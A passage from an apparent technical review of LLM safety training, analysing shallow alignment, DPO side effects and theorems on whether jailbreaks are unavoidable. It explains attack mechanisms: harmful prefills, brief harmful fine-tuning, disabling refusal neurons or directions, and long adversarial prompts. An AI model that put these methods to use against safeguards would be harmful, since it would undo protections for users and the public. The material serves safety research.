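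For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of another, much as it had done with "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal states were for the two answers. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but helped less.

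Later work changes the loss. *Rethinking DPO* proposes a bounded version that the rejected answer cannot dominate. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one whose effective strength grows as the preferred answer's probability falls. They report less displacement, although they trained on summaries of Reddit posts rather than refusals. They also prove that a penalty can yield a DPO-style loss only if the best solution gives every answer a probability above zero. So these changes can stop probability from drifting towards harmful answers, but can't make those answers impossible.

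In principle, displacement is less of a threat to RLHF because the model trains on answers it samples itself. A harmful answer that gained probability would soon appear in a batch and receive a low score.

### The first few tokens

Safety training affects some parts of an answer more than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) collected a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. At each token of these answers, they measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model and those of its pretrained base. For both the Llama 2 and Gemma models tested, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

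A second measurement shows why so little change can be enough. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training only needed to teach it to start one.

This matters for the residual harmful probability, because the probability of a harmful answer splits into two factors:

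$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(\text{opening} \mid x) \times \pi(\text{rest} \mid x, \text{opening}).$$

Suppose training cuts the chance of a harmful opening to one in a million but leaves a 90% chance that the model completes the harmful response once it has begun. The probability of the full response is the product, $9 \times 10^{-7}$, which looks safe. If another wording raises the chance of the opening to one half and the second factor stays the same, the product becomes 0.45. If the model also has a 50% chance of switching to a refusal at each of the next 20 tokens, the probability under the new wording falls below one in two million. A measurement on the original prompt gives only the product, so a low value doesn't show which factor is small.

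The second factor had a large effect in the 2024 tests. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 42% of cases. Qi and colleagues reduced this to 2.8% by training the model further on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. Ordinary training gives a model almost no practice in switching to a refusal partway through an answer, because people don't naturally write such examples and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely generates them.

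Several later papers look for a deeper cause. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a model becomes more certain of the next token once an answer has taken a direction. If the base model gives the next token of a training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction at that position is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. When $\epsilon$ is small, supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore have little effect on late tokens, at least at the start of training. In the models Lyu and colleagues measured, however, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which doesn't show that the gradient shrinks, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the effect.

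*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to token position, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients because everything later depends on them. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, claims to prove instead that gradients concentrate wherever an answer's harmfulness is decided and vanish after that point. The data may contribute too, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues find in *Shallow Preference Signals* that early tokens often distinguish the preferred answer.

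*ShallowDefend* (2026) gives some support to Young's account over the position-based one. Its model writes an assessment of the request before giving its decision. The difference between the trained and untrained versions spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Most ordinary refusals reveal the decision in their first words, which would explain why the difference usually appears there.

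Other results qualify the finding. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary DPO scored 3.3 on average across three models, and a staged form of training scored 9.0. So ordinary DPO had some effect that deep into the answer, and changing the order of training nearly tripled it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer goes on, if the states are read at an inserted marker of the kind that opens the assistant's turn. The model may therefore have the information it needs to stop, even when it continues.

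### Redistributed or removed?

These findings have popularized the broader claim that preference tuning makes some of a model's existing behaviors more likely and others less likely, but removes none of them. According to the related Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style of answer to use. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines superficial knowledge precisely enough to measure it, as whatever a model could acquire by restyling its choice of tokens without changing the causal relationships the model captures between tokens.

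The claim is exactly true of the ideal solution to the training objective, which only reweights the reference model's answers. For real models, the evidence is indirect but fairly strong. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that six further training updates on a small harmful dataset raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates are far too few to teach a model a wide range of dangerous subjects, so most of the ability must have survived safety training.

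Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) reports that several studies traced refusal to a few thousand neurons, and that disabling those neurons removed it with negligible effect on the model's general abilities. This suggests that tuning did not erase the harmful knowledge, because disabling refusal would not bring erased knowledge back.

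However, the evidence comes from particular models and training recipes, and the location of refusal can change. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually disabled the critical neurons during preference training, so that the model had to relearn refusal using other parts of the network. Afterwards, disabling three times as many neurons did little to bring back harmful answers. This shows that refusal doesn't have to be easy to remove by disabling a few neurons, but it doesn't show that the model has lost its harmful knowledge.

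The mathematics also doesn't show whether preference tuning removes an ability, because an answer can keep a positive probability after the model has lost any real competence at it. Real training changes weights that many abilities share, so it could damage some of them. A better test is how much effort it takes to restore the ability, and so far it has taken little effort after preference tuning. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or training a model to unlearn it, aims at removal directly.

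### How far refusal carries

Models often behave much better than the worst case a bound permits, and refusal does carry over to many wordings that no one trained on. Claude Opus 5 had a perfect result on single-turn election-integrity requests, and it is very unlikely to have done this by matching each request to a remembered example. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further, using only 256 harmful requests, to help it recover after it had started a response badly. This training also cut the success rate of an automated attack that changes the wording of requests from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark.

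More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko designed their method to stop attackers who can alter a model's internals, and trained on a small set of samples that included no disguised requests. The four models they retrained, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, also resisted a broad range of attacks that change only the prompt. In the best case, an attack's success rate fell by about 90%, which is hard to explain unless the models learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrasings.

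One plausible explanation is that a model represents requests partly by meaning, so different wordings of the same request produce similar internal states. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a similar effect in answers, where DPO also raised the probability of answers that resembled the preferred one but appeared in no comparison. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite work that switched off refusal by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations, which suggests that many kinds of harmful request trigger the same mechanism. A shared mechanism would help a few hundred examples cover many wordings, but a framing that keeps a request from triggering it could also prevent refusal for many concepts.

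## Can a prompt turn a small probability into a large one?

A low probability of harmful behaviour on one prompt is reassuring only if it stays low when the prompt changes. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a class of models in which a few sentences of context can bring out harmful behaviour that starts with a weight of one in a billion. The paper's theorem assumes much more than a harmful probability above zero, so it does not prove that nobody can ever fix jailbreaks, although some readers think it does.

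### A mixture of two writers

The framework, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats a model as a distribution over whole texts, with the prompt counted as part of the text. Imagine that two writers produce these texts. One is ill-behaved, with distribution $P_-$, and the other is well-behaved, with distribution $P_+$. A random draw at the start of each text picks the ill-behaved writer with probability $\alpha$, so the model's probability for a text $s$ is

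$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s).$$

A model pretrained on forums, encyclopaedias and code learns something like a mixture of those sources. Wolf and colleagues sort these sources into two groups.

Because the draw happens once per text, the prompt is evidence about which writer is at work. Let $w(s)$ be the weight of the ill-behaved writer after prompt $s$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

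Suppose $\alpha$ is $10^{-9}$ and the ill-behaved writer is a trillion times more likely than the other to produce the prompt. The odds are then 1,000 to 1 that the ill-behaved writer will also produce the answer. The network's parameters have not changed, and the network doesn't have to do any Bayesian calculation, because the formula follows from the mixture by arithmetic.

### How long the prompt has to be

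The theorem needs the two writers to stay different. Take a text by the ill-behaved writer, stop after any number of sentences, and compare the two writers' distributions for the next sentence. The model meets the condition if the KL divergence between them is, on average, always greater than some fixed $\beta$, which Wolf and colleagues call distinguishability. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty in preference tuning, which has the same symbol.) Over $n$ sentences the evidence adds up:

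$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_-}\left[\log \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}\right] > \beta n.$$

With $\beta = 20$, a typical sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved writer by at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

The framework also needs a measure of behaviour. A function $B$ scores each sentence from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good), and $\gamma$ is a negative number that the ill-behaved writer's average score never exceeds, whatever text comes first. The theorem states that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

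$$n = \frac{\log(1/\alpha) + \log(1/\varepsilon) + \log 4}{\beta}.$$

The proof starts with the average log ratio over texts of $n$ sentences. If this average exceeds $\beta n$, at least one text has a log ratio above $\beta n$. After that text, the well-behaved writer has a weight of at most $e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$. Scores lie between $-1$ and $+1$, so this weight can move the average score by at most $2e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$, which is $\varepsilon/2$ at the stated length.

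The table gives the sufficient length in sentences for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, before rounding up.

| Initial weight $\alpha$ | $\beta = 20$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 1.3 | 5.3 | 27 |
| $10^{-18}$ | 2.4 | 9.5 | 47 |
| $10^{-30}$ | 3.8 | 15 | 75 |

At $\beta = 20$, cutting $\alpha$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-18}$ lengthens the required prompt by only about one sentence, because a single sentence can offset a 485-million-fold reduction in $\alpha$. To make the required prompt 1,000 sentences long, a developer would have to reduce $\alpha$ to about $10^{-8683}$.

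A developer can't treat these lengths as a safety margin, though, because a suitable prompt certainly exists at these lengths and a shorter one may exist too.

Harmful answers also need not become nearly certain, because the theorem guarantees only that the model comes to behave about as badly as the ill-behaved writer, who may be only moderately bad. With $\gamma = -0.2$, for example, this writer could produce the worst possible sentence 60% of the time and a perfectly good one the other 40%. The score also covers only the next sentence, whereas dangerous instructions usually take many. Wolf and colleagues note that one could score paragraphs or longer passages instead, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

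### Safety prompts and repeated sampling

Many developers put a fixed safety prompt in front of whatever the user writes. In the mixture, this prompt is evidence for the well-behaved writer, and an attacker has to outweigh it. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that a safety prompt of $m$ sentences increases the sufficient length by

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\, m + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}} + 1.$$

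Here $\beta'$ limits the average evidence per sentence of the safety prompt, $\sigma$ measures how much that evidence varies, and the result holds with probability $1-\delta$ over safety prompts that the well-behaved writer might produce. With $\beta = 20$, $\beta' = 30$, $\sigma^2 = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a ten-sentence safety prompt adds about 19.5 sentences. That is far more than the one sentence gained by cutting $\alpha$ a billionfold, but still finite.

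Similarly, in a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the well-behaved writer, so a user who starts gently may have to write more in total. The amount the user must write grows with the length of the model's replies.

Choosing the best of $n$ answers helps even less in this theory. Suppose a reward function always scores answers from the well-behaved writer higher. A bad answer is chosen only when all $n$ come from the ill-behaved writer, which has probability $w^n$. If $w$ is one half, 20 samples reduce the chance of a bad answer to about one in a million. But if the prompt has pushed $w$ close enough to 1, $w^n is also close to 1. Choosing among $n$ answers increases the sufficient prompt length by only $\log n / \beta$, which is about a third of a sentence for 1,000 samples and $\beta = 20$.

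### The measurements on Llama 2

In 2023, Wolf and colleagues tried to estimate these quantities for Llama 2 13B Chat, a model that Meta had tuned with RLHF. Nobody knows how to extract the parts of a mixture from a network, so they used the original chat model to represent the well-behaved writer and a copy they had fine-tuned to show an undesirable trait to represent the ill-behaved one. The traits they tested involved personality and opinion, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration, rather than a willingness to give dangerous instructions.

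They estimated $\beta$ at about 20 for disagreeableness and about 10 for opposition to immigration. Across their experiments, they suggest that $\beta$ ranges from 5 to 20 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 18 to 30, which puts $\alpha$ between roughly $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-13}$.

They then gave the chat model increasingly long adversarial prompts and measured how far it diverged from a fine-tuned copy. The divergence fell towards zero, and they used a straight line through the early points to estimate that the behaviour would change at about three sentences. They also labelled the responses by hand, and the share of good ones dropped at a similar prompt length. The default safety prompt delayed the drop by about one sentence. Some responses showed the trait and others tried to avoid it, much as expected from a mixture.

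The stand-ins, however, are a weak basis for the numbers. If $P_-$ is part of the model with weight $\alpha$, then $P(s) \ge \alpha P_-(s)$ for every text, so the divergence of $P_-$ from the full model, summed over all the sentences of a text, can't exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$. But for the fine-tuned copy used to estimate $\beta = 20$, the divergence stayed high from sentence to sentence, and the copy's text did not make the chat model misbehave. If that continued, the total would eventually exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$ for any positive $\alpha$.

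The copy in the later experiment fits better, but it implies a smaller $\alpha$ than Wolf and colleagues estimate. They use the divergence before any prompt as their estimate of $\log(1/\alpha)$. If the divergence starts at $L$ and falls linearly to zero over three sentences, it adds up to $L + \tfrac{2}{3}L + \tfrac{1}{3}L = 2L$, so $\log(1/\alpha)$ would have to be at least twice their estimate. They describe their values as approximations. The experiment is better evidence that short prompts could change this model's behaviour than that its distribution is the mixture in the theorem.

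Wolf and colleagues also ran the test on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had no safety training, and estimated its $\beta$ at 1 to 2, about a fifth of the value for the chat model. They conjecture that RLHF lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$, making bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. These changes could in principle shorten the sufficient prompt. The formula gives 5.3 sentences with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 2$, but 2.7 with $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ and $\beta = 10$. In the tests, though, the pretrained model gave bad responses after a single sentence, while the chat model still gave only good ones.

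Later work supports the part of the conjecture about $\alpha$. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a Bayesian model to the way Llama 3.1 8B picks up behaviour from its context, before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour, but the behaviour came back with enough context. In small models trained on artificial data, light supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the initial probabilities, while DPO also changed what the models had learned about each task, including the one it was meant to favour. Preference tuning may therefore do more than lower $\alpha$, but none of these results shows that it raises $\beta$.

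### A harmful probability that no prompt can raise

If each sentence a model writes has a $10^{-9}$ probability of being harmful, whatever came before, then no prompt can make the next sentence more likely to be harmful. The model will still eventually produce a harmful sentence if it runs for long enough.

The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no fixed $\alpha$ works for texts of every length. Score harmful sentences $-1$ and all others $+1$. For the ill-behaved writer's average score to stay below zero, each of its sentences must have more than an even chance of being harmful, so it writes $n$ harmful sentences in a row with probability greater than $2^{-n}$. The model as a whole does so with probability $10^{-9n}$. Since $\alpha P_-(s)$ can never exceed $P(s)$,

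$$\alpha \le \frac{10^{-9n}}{2^{-n}} = (2 \times 10^{-9})^n.$$

For one sentence this allows an $\alpha$ of up to $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but for ten sentences the limit is about $10^{-87}$. The limit goes to zero as $n$ grows, but the theorem requires a single positive $\alpha$ for all lengths.

Now suppose that the random draw happens once per text: with probability $10^{-9}$ the model writes only harmful sentences, and otherwise it writes none. Its first sentence has the same chance of being harmful as before, and no number of sampled first sentences could distinguish the two models. But if the text so far consists of harmful sentences, this model is certain to write another.

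The theorem therefore requires both a residual probability of harmful output and context that can raise it enough to overcome the low starting weight. A useful model can't ignore context, but the effect of context on its harmful probability could be limited. If no text were more than a million times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$, and $\alpha$ were $10^{-15}$, the ill-behaved writer's weight could never rise above about $10^{-9}$.

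The optimum of the preference-tuning objective can also behave this way. Suppose that after every prompt the reference model refuses with probability at least one in a million, that the reward for refusal is 7.1 units higher than for any harmful answer, and that the penalty strength is 0.1. The odds of harm are then at most $10^6 \times e^{-71}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-25}$, on every prompt. So the objective itself doesn't rule out a guarantee that holds for all prompts, although real reward gaps vary with the wording and training only approximates the optimum.

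### Does context work this way in real models?

Real models do respond to context, and over the ranges that researchers have measured, they often respond roughly as the mixture predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how Llama 3.1 8B shifted from its normal persona to others, including psychopathic and narcissistic ones, as evidence for the new persona built up in the context. With $N$ pieces of evidence, they describe the log-odds of the new persona as

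$$b + g N^{1-\eta},$$

where $b$ is the starting value and $g$ and $\eta$ are constants fitted to the data. On data left out of the fitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The probability changes slowly at first, then rises sharply and levels off.

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues let $\beta$ shrink in proportion to $n^{-\eta}$ as the text length $n$ grows, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Evidence then adds up more slowly than in the main theorem, but the total still grows without limit, so a suitable prompt still exists, though it may be much longer. With $\eta = 0.5$ and an initial $\beta$ of 1, the sufficient length for $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ rises from 27 sentences to about 710. Cutting $\alpha$ to $10^{-18}$ then adds around 1,500 sentences, compared with 21 when $\beta$ is constant. How much a developer gains by lowering $\alpha$ therefore depends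 heavily on how quickly evidence accumulates.

These experiments used yes-or-no questions about personality, and agreeing with a callous statement is very different from giving working instructions for a weapon. They also used at most 128 pieces of evidence, so they can't show whether the trend continues indefinitely, as the theorem requires. A good fit also doesn't show that a model works by Bayesian updating. Arora and colleagues found that curves with no Bayesian basis fitted their data about as well, and they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

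*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) also gives direct evidence against exact Bayesian learning. Its experiments used data whose order carries no information. If a Bayesian learner fills in missing observations with its own guesses, its prediction should stay the same on average, since it has learned nothing new. In some settings, the predictions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted instead. This counts against simple Bayesian accounts of how models learn from examples, but it doesn't refute the mixture of Wolf and colleagues, because their two writers can have any distributions over text, including ones in which order matters.

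Wolf and colleagues offer evidence for the mixture itself from the internal states of earlier LLaMA models. A simple classifier separated desirable from undesirable statements with about 95% accuracy on average across 100 behaviours. This shows that the models represented the difference, but not that their output contained an ill-behaved part with a fixed weight. A model that refused more firmly as a conversation got worse would also need to recognise harmful text.

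So the mixture is a reasonable rough description of how some behaviours respond to context. We don't yet know whether it holds for refusals about one dangerous concept, over texts of any length.

### A prompt can exist without anyone finding it

Real prompts must fit in a context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. In the counterexample, limiting texts to $N$ sentences allows a positive $\alpha$ of $10^{-9N}$. But the formula then requires a prompt slightly longer than $N$ sentences, which doesn't fit, so the theorem remains true but doesn't predict a successful attack.

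For the values estimated on Llama 2, the window offers no such protection. A window of a million tokens holds about 50,000 sentences of 20 tokens each. At $\beta = 20$, $\alpha$ would have to be around $10^{-434{,}000}$ for the sufficient prompt length to fill that window. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as guardrails, but at a high $\beta$ the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make the model nearly useless.

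Even a short prompt can be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{282}$ strings of 60 tokens, or roughly three sentences. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request unless the prompt contains a secret random code of 128 bits. A successful prompt exists, so the model fails the uniform guarantee completely. But an attacker who knew nothing about the code and tried a billion possibilities a second would need around $10^{22}$ years to try them all. Computer security often relies on this kind of protection, since a password that grants access always exists but can be hard to guess.

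The mixture is less protective than a password because each suitable sentence shifts the odds, while a wrong password usually reveals nothing about the right one. Wolf and colleagues also prove that, under an extra condition on how much the evidence varies, most sufficiently long texts by the ill-behaved writer will work as prompts. An attacker can't consult that writer, because it exists only in the theory. But the researchers' tests on Llama 2 succeeded without it, so finding such prompts was practical for that model. Whether it is practical for another model depends on that model's training and on what the attacker can observe, and the theorem doesn't establish a minimum effort.

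### Does the theorem mean that jailbreaks are here to stay?

Summaries of the theorem tend to leave out its conditions. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper about a platform for testing groups of AI agents, describes it as proof that prompts of bounded length can elicit any behaviour to which the base model gives a positive probability. In the counterexample, the base model gives a behaviour a positive probability, but prompts of bounded length cannot elicit it. Wolf and colleagues have encouraged the broad reading. Their abstract limits the result to their framework, but their slides for a 2024 conference talk conclude that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt."

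The theorem also concerns a general behaviour rather than a concept in the sense of Su and colleagues. The ill-behaved writer has to behave badly after every text, which fits a rude persona but is an odd description of a model that gives instructions for a nerve agent only to people who ask for them. The theorem's prompt can also be any text, so it might not be a plausible request for the information.

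The proof covers the model's own distribution and a few ways of prompting it or selecting its answers. Best-of-$n$ selection must return one of the answers, even if all of them are bad. The theorem does not cover a separate check that could withhold every answer.

As an alternative, the slides propose adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, moderate adjustments of this kind changed the log-odds of a persona by a roughly constant amount, whatever the context. If the same held for harmful answers, the adjustment would act like a lower $\alpha$, and an attacker could offset it with a longer prompt.

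## Is jailbreaking a harmful concept provably unavoidable?

The mixture theorem concerns a general tendency to behave badly. *Mission Impossible*, the 2024 paper that introduced the split between query and concept, is closer to the question of refusal because its main theorem is about one harmful concept and an attacker who changes only the wording. Su and colleagues call jailbreaking "unpreventable under reasonable assumptions" in their abstract, but only "hard to avoid after alignment" in their slides, where they also limit the result to current RLHF-based training. The proof is sound apart from an approximation that makes little difference. However, its lower bound contains a factor that depends on how well safety training works, and the theorem does not limit that factor's size.

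### What the proof assumes

Su and colleagues imagine a ground truth that gives every plausible prompt the correct distribution over answers. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that these are a tiny fraction of all possible texts. The query can change how likely each answer is but can't add or remove any. A plain request for a cake recipe and one set in a fairy tale would have the same possible answers, with different probabilities.

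They also assume that a tuned model's possible answers about the concept still include meaningful ones, some harmful and some safe, with at most a few irrelevant ones. This excludes a model that replies to everything with the same sentence.

The last assumption concerns the attacker, who starts from a direct prompt, meaning a plain request for the harmful concept. By searching through other queries, the attacker can shift the model's distribution over answers towards the harmful ones by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The proof also assumes that some wording achieves a shift of $\varepsilon$, because it counts a model as jailbroken whenever a shift of that size would be enough.

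The assumption about possible answers is an idealisation. Softmax gives every text a nonzero probability, so every prompt has the same list of possible answers. Shortening the list requires a probability cutoff, and rewording the prompt can then push an answer across it, as can happen with top-p decoding.

The assumption that harmful answers remain possible is easier to accept, because the optimum of the preference-tuning objective has this property. But it contributes little to the proof, because it sets no minimum probability for harmful answers. A model that gives them a total probability of $10^{-30}$ still satisfies it.

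### What pretraining contributes

Su and colleagues first prove that a well-trained base model imitates harmful material in its training data. They measure a model's error on a prompt by the total variation distance between the model's answer distribution and the ground-truth distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of answers under the two distributions. If harmful answers have a total probability of 0.6 under the ground truth and the distance is 0.1, they have a probability of at least 0.5 under the model.

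Their bound belongs to PAC-Bayesian theory, which treats training as a move from one distribution over models, $\rho_0$, to another, $\rho$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training prompts that are harmful (not the weight of the ill-behaved writer, which had the same symbol). Write $\hat R$ for the average error on $N$ training prompts and $R_h$ for the expected error on harmful prompts. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training prompts,

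$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[R_h] \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\hat R] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0) + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}\right).$$

The expression in brackets bounds the average error over all prompts. As with a test on general traffic, the bound is weaker for a rare kind of prompt, here by a factor of $1/\alpha$.

Su and colleagues use a rough figure of 0.2% for $\alpha$, which makes the factor 500. Showing that the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.1 would then require the expression in brackets to be at most 0.0002. In their estimate, the KL term is about as large as the number of weights in the model. With a billion weights, the square root alone would fall to 0.0002 only with about $10^{16}$ prompts, far more than a training corpus contains.

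So the bound doesn't prove much about a real model, but its conclusion is hardly in doubt, because the base Llama model answered most harmful requests in the 2024 tests of shallow alignment. The disputed claim is about what happens after tuning.

### Models as points on a simplex

For a fixed concept and direct prompt with only three possible answers, a model's behaviour is three probabilities that add up to 1. Each such triple is a point in a triangle. At each corner the model always gives one particular answer, and at the centre it gives all three equally often. With $n$ answers, the triangle becomes a shape with $n$ corners in $n-1$ dimensions, called a simplex.

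Suppose that one of the three answers is harmful and that a prompt counts as a jailbreak when the model gives that answer with probability at least $p = 0.05$. Models below this threshold lie in a thin strip along the side opposite the harmful corner, covering 9.75% of the triangle. Su and colleagues call such a region the safe zone and the rest of the simplex the harmful zone.

Training is partly random, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so repeated runs of the same method would produce models at different points on the simplex. An attacker can jailbreak any model in the harmful zone with the direct prompt. For a model in the safe zone but within $\varepsilon$ of the border, the attacker needs a different wording, which by assumption they can find. The attacker fails only against models deeper inside the safe zone.

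The theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that training produces a model the attacker can jailbreak:

$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1 - \Phi(a_\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and

$$a_\varepsilon = a + \sqrt{n-1}\;\varepsilon, \qquad a \approx \frac{|E_h(c)| - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}},$$

where $|E_h(c)|$ is the number of harmful answers. The expression $1 - \Phi(a_\varepsilon)$ estimates the share of the simplex that lies in the safe zone and out of the attacker's reach.

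The factor $\gamma_s$ accounts for training not spreading models evenly over the simplex. It is the largest ratio, at any point in the out-of-reach region, of the density of models that training produces to the density they would have if spread evenly. The probability that training produces a model in this region is therefore at most $\gamma_s$ times the region's share of the simplex, and subtracting this bound from 1 gives the theorem.

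### A thousand answers, sixty of them harmful

Suppose there are $n = 1{,}000$ possible answers, 60 of them harmful, and $p$ is still 0.05. We can pick a point uniformly from the simplex by cutting a stick of length 1 at 999 uniformly random places and using the lengths of the 1,000 pieces as probabilities. If the first 60 pieces belong to the harmful answers, their total length is below 0.05 exactly when at least 60 of the cuts fall in the first 0.05 of the stick.

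On average about 50 cuts fall there, with a standard deviation of 6.9, so 60 or more is somewhat unusual. The formula gives $a = 1.31$ and a safe zone that fills 9.4% of the simplex. (An exact calculation gives 8.6%, so the normal approximation is close.)

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the lower bound is 0.906 when $\gamma_s = 1$ and 0.53 when $\gamma_s = 5$. When $\gamma_s$ is above 10.6, the bound is negative, and the theorem gives no information because a probability can't be less than zero.

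If the attacker shifts the distribution by $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the formula adds $\sqrt{999} \times 0.02 \approx 0.63$ to $a$, and the part of the simplex out of reach shrinks to 2.6%. The bound rises to 0.974 for $\gamma_s = 1$ and stays above zero until $\gamma_s$ reaches about 39.

These bounds apply to the models that training might produce, so a bound of 0.974 doesn't mean that 97.4% of prompts work or that an attack succeeds 97.4% of the time. A model can count as jailbroken because of a single prompt, even if that prompt draws a harmful answer in only one attempt out of 20.

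The formula understates the effect of $\varepsilon$, and a step in the proof by Su and colleagues gives a tighter result. If total variation measures the shift, an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ can raise the total probability of harmful answers by 0.02. The attacker then fails only against models that give harmful answers a total probability below 0.03 on the direct prompt. By exact calculation, these models occupy less than one millionth of the simplex, so the bound would remain above zero until $\gamma_s$ exceeded a million. This is a much stronger bound, but $\gamma_s can be much larger than a million, so the bound can still fall to zero.

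### Alignment makes the bound empty

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the attacker just sends the plain request. A bound of 0.906 then means that at least nine in ten models would give a harmful answer to that request at least 5% of the time. Developers would notice, since 200 samples from such a model would almost certainly include a harmful answer. The models they release refuse plain requests far more reliably, so the models their training produces can't be uniformly distributed over the simplex.

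Suppose that 99% of training runs produce a model in the safe zone. That zone fills 9.4% of the simplex, so somewhere in it the density of models must be at least $0.99/0.094 \approx 10.5$ times the uniform density. This makes $\gamma_s$ at least 10.5 and the lower bound at most 0.01. In general, at $\varepsilon = 0$ the bound can never exceed the true share of runs that end in the harmful zone, so if most runs end in the safe zone, $\gamma_s$ must be large enough to keep the bound at or below that share.

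Successful alignment would make $\gamma_s$ enormous. Suppose that half of all runs give harmful answers a total probability below 0.001 on the direct prompt. Such points make up only about $7 \times 10^{-84}$ of the simplex, so $\gamma_s$ would be at least about $7 \times 10^{82}$. The bound is then vacuous, even with the tighter calculation for $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Under the theorem's assumptions, those models can't be jailbroken, because a shift of 0.02 can't raise a harmful total of 0.001 to 0.05.

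The theorem therefore proves that jailbreaks are likely if training does not strongly concentrate models in the part of the safe zone that the attacker can't reach. Safety training aims to concentrate them there, and developers want to know whether it succeeds. An empty bound doesn't show that it has. Because $\gamma_s$ is a maximum, a small cluster of very safe models could make it huge even if most training runs still produce unsafe ones.

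Researchers also can't realistically estimate $\gamma_s$ by experiment, because it is a maximum density in 999 dimensions and training a large model even a hundred times would be extremely expensive. If they did have a hundred trained models, they could more simply measure how often each one answers harmfully, and they wouldn't need the theorem.

The same weak point exists in the work that inspired the proof. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied adversarial examples, images that a small change moves into the wrong class. In one version of their result, images are points on a sphere in $n$ dimensions, and the classifier assigns the correct class to no more than half the sphere. A random image from that class is misclassified, or lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point that is, with probability at least

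$$1 - V_c \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

$V_c$ is the maximum density of the class relative to a uniform distribution, so it plays the same role as $\gamma_s$. In 1,000 dimensions with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 99.6% when $V_c = 1$ and becomes uninformative once $V_c$ exceeds about 236.

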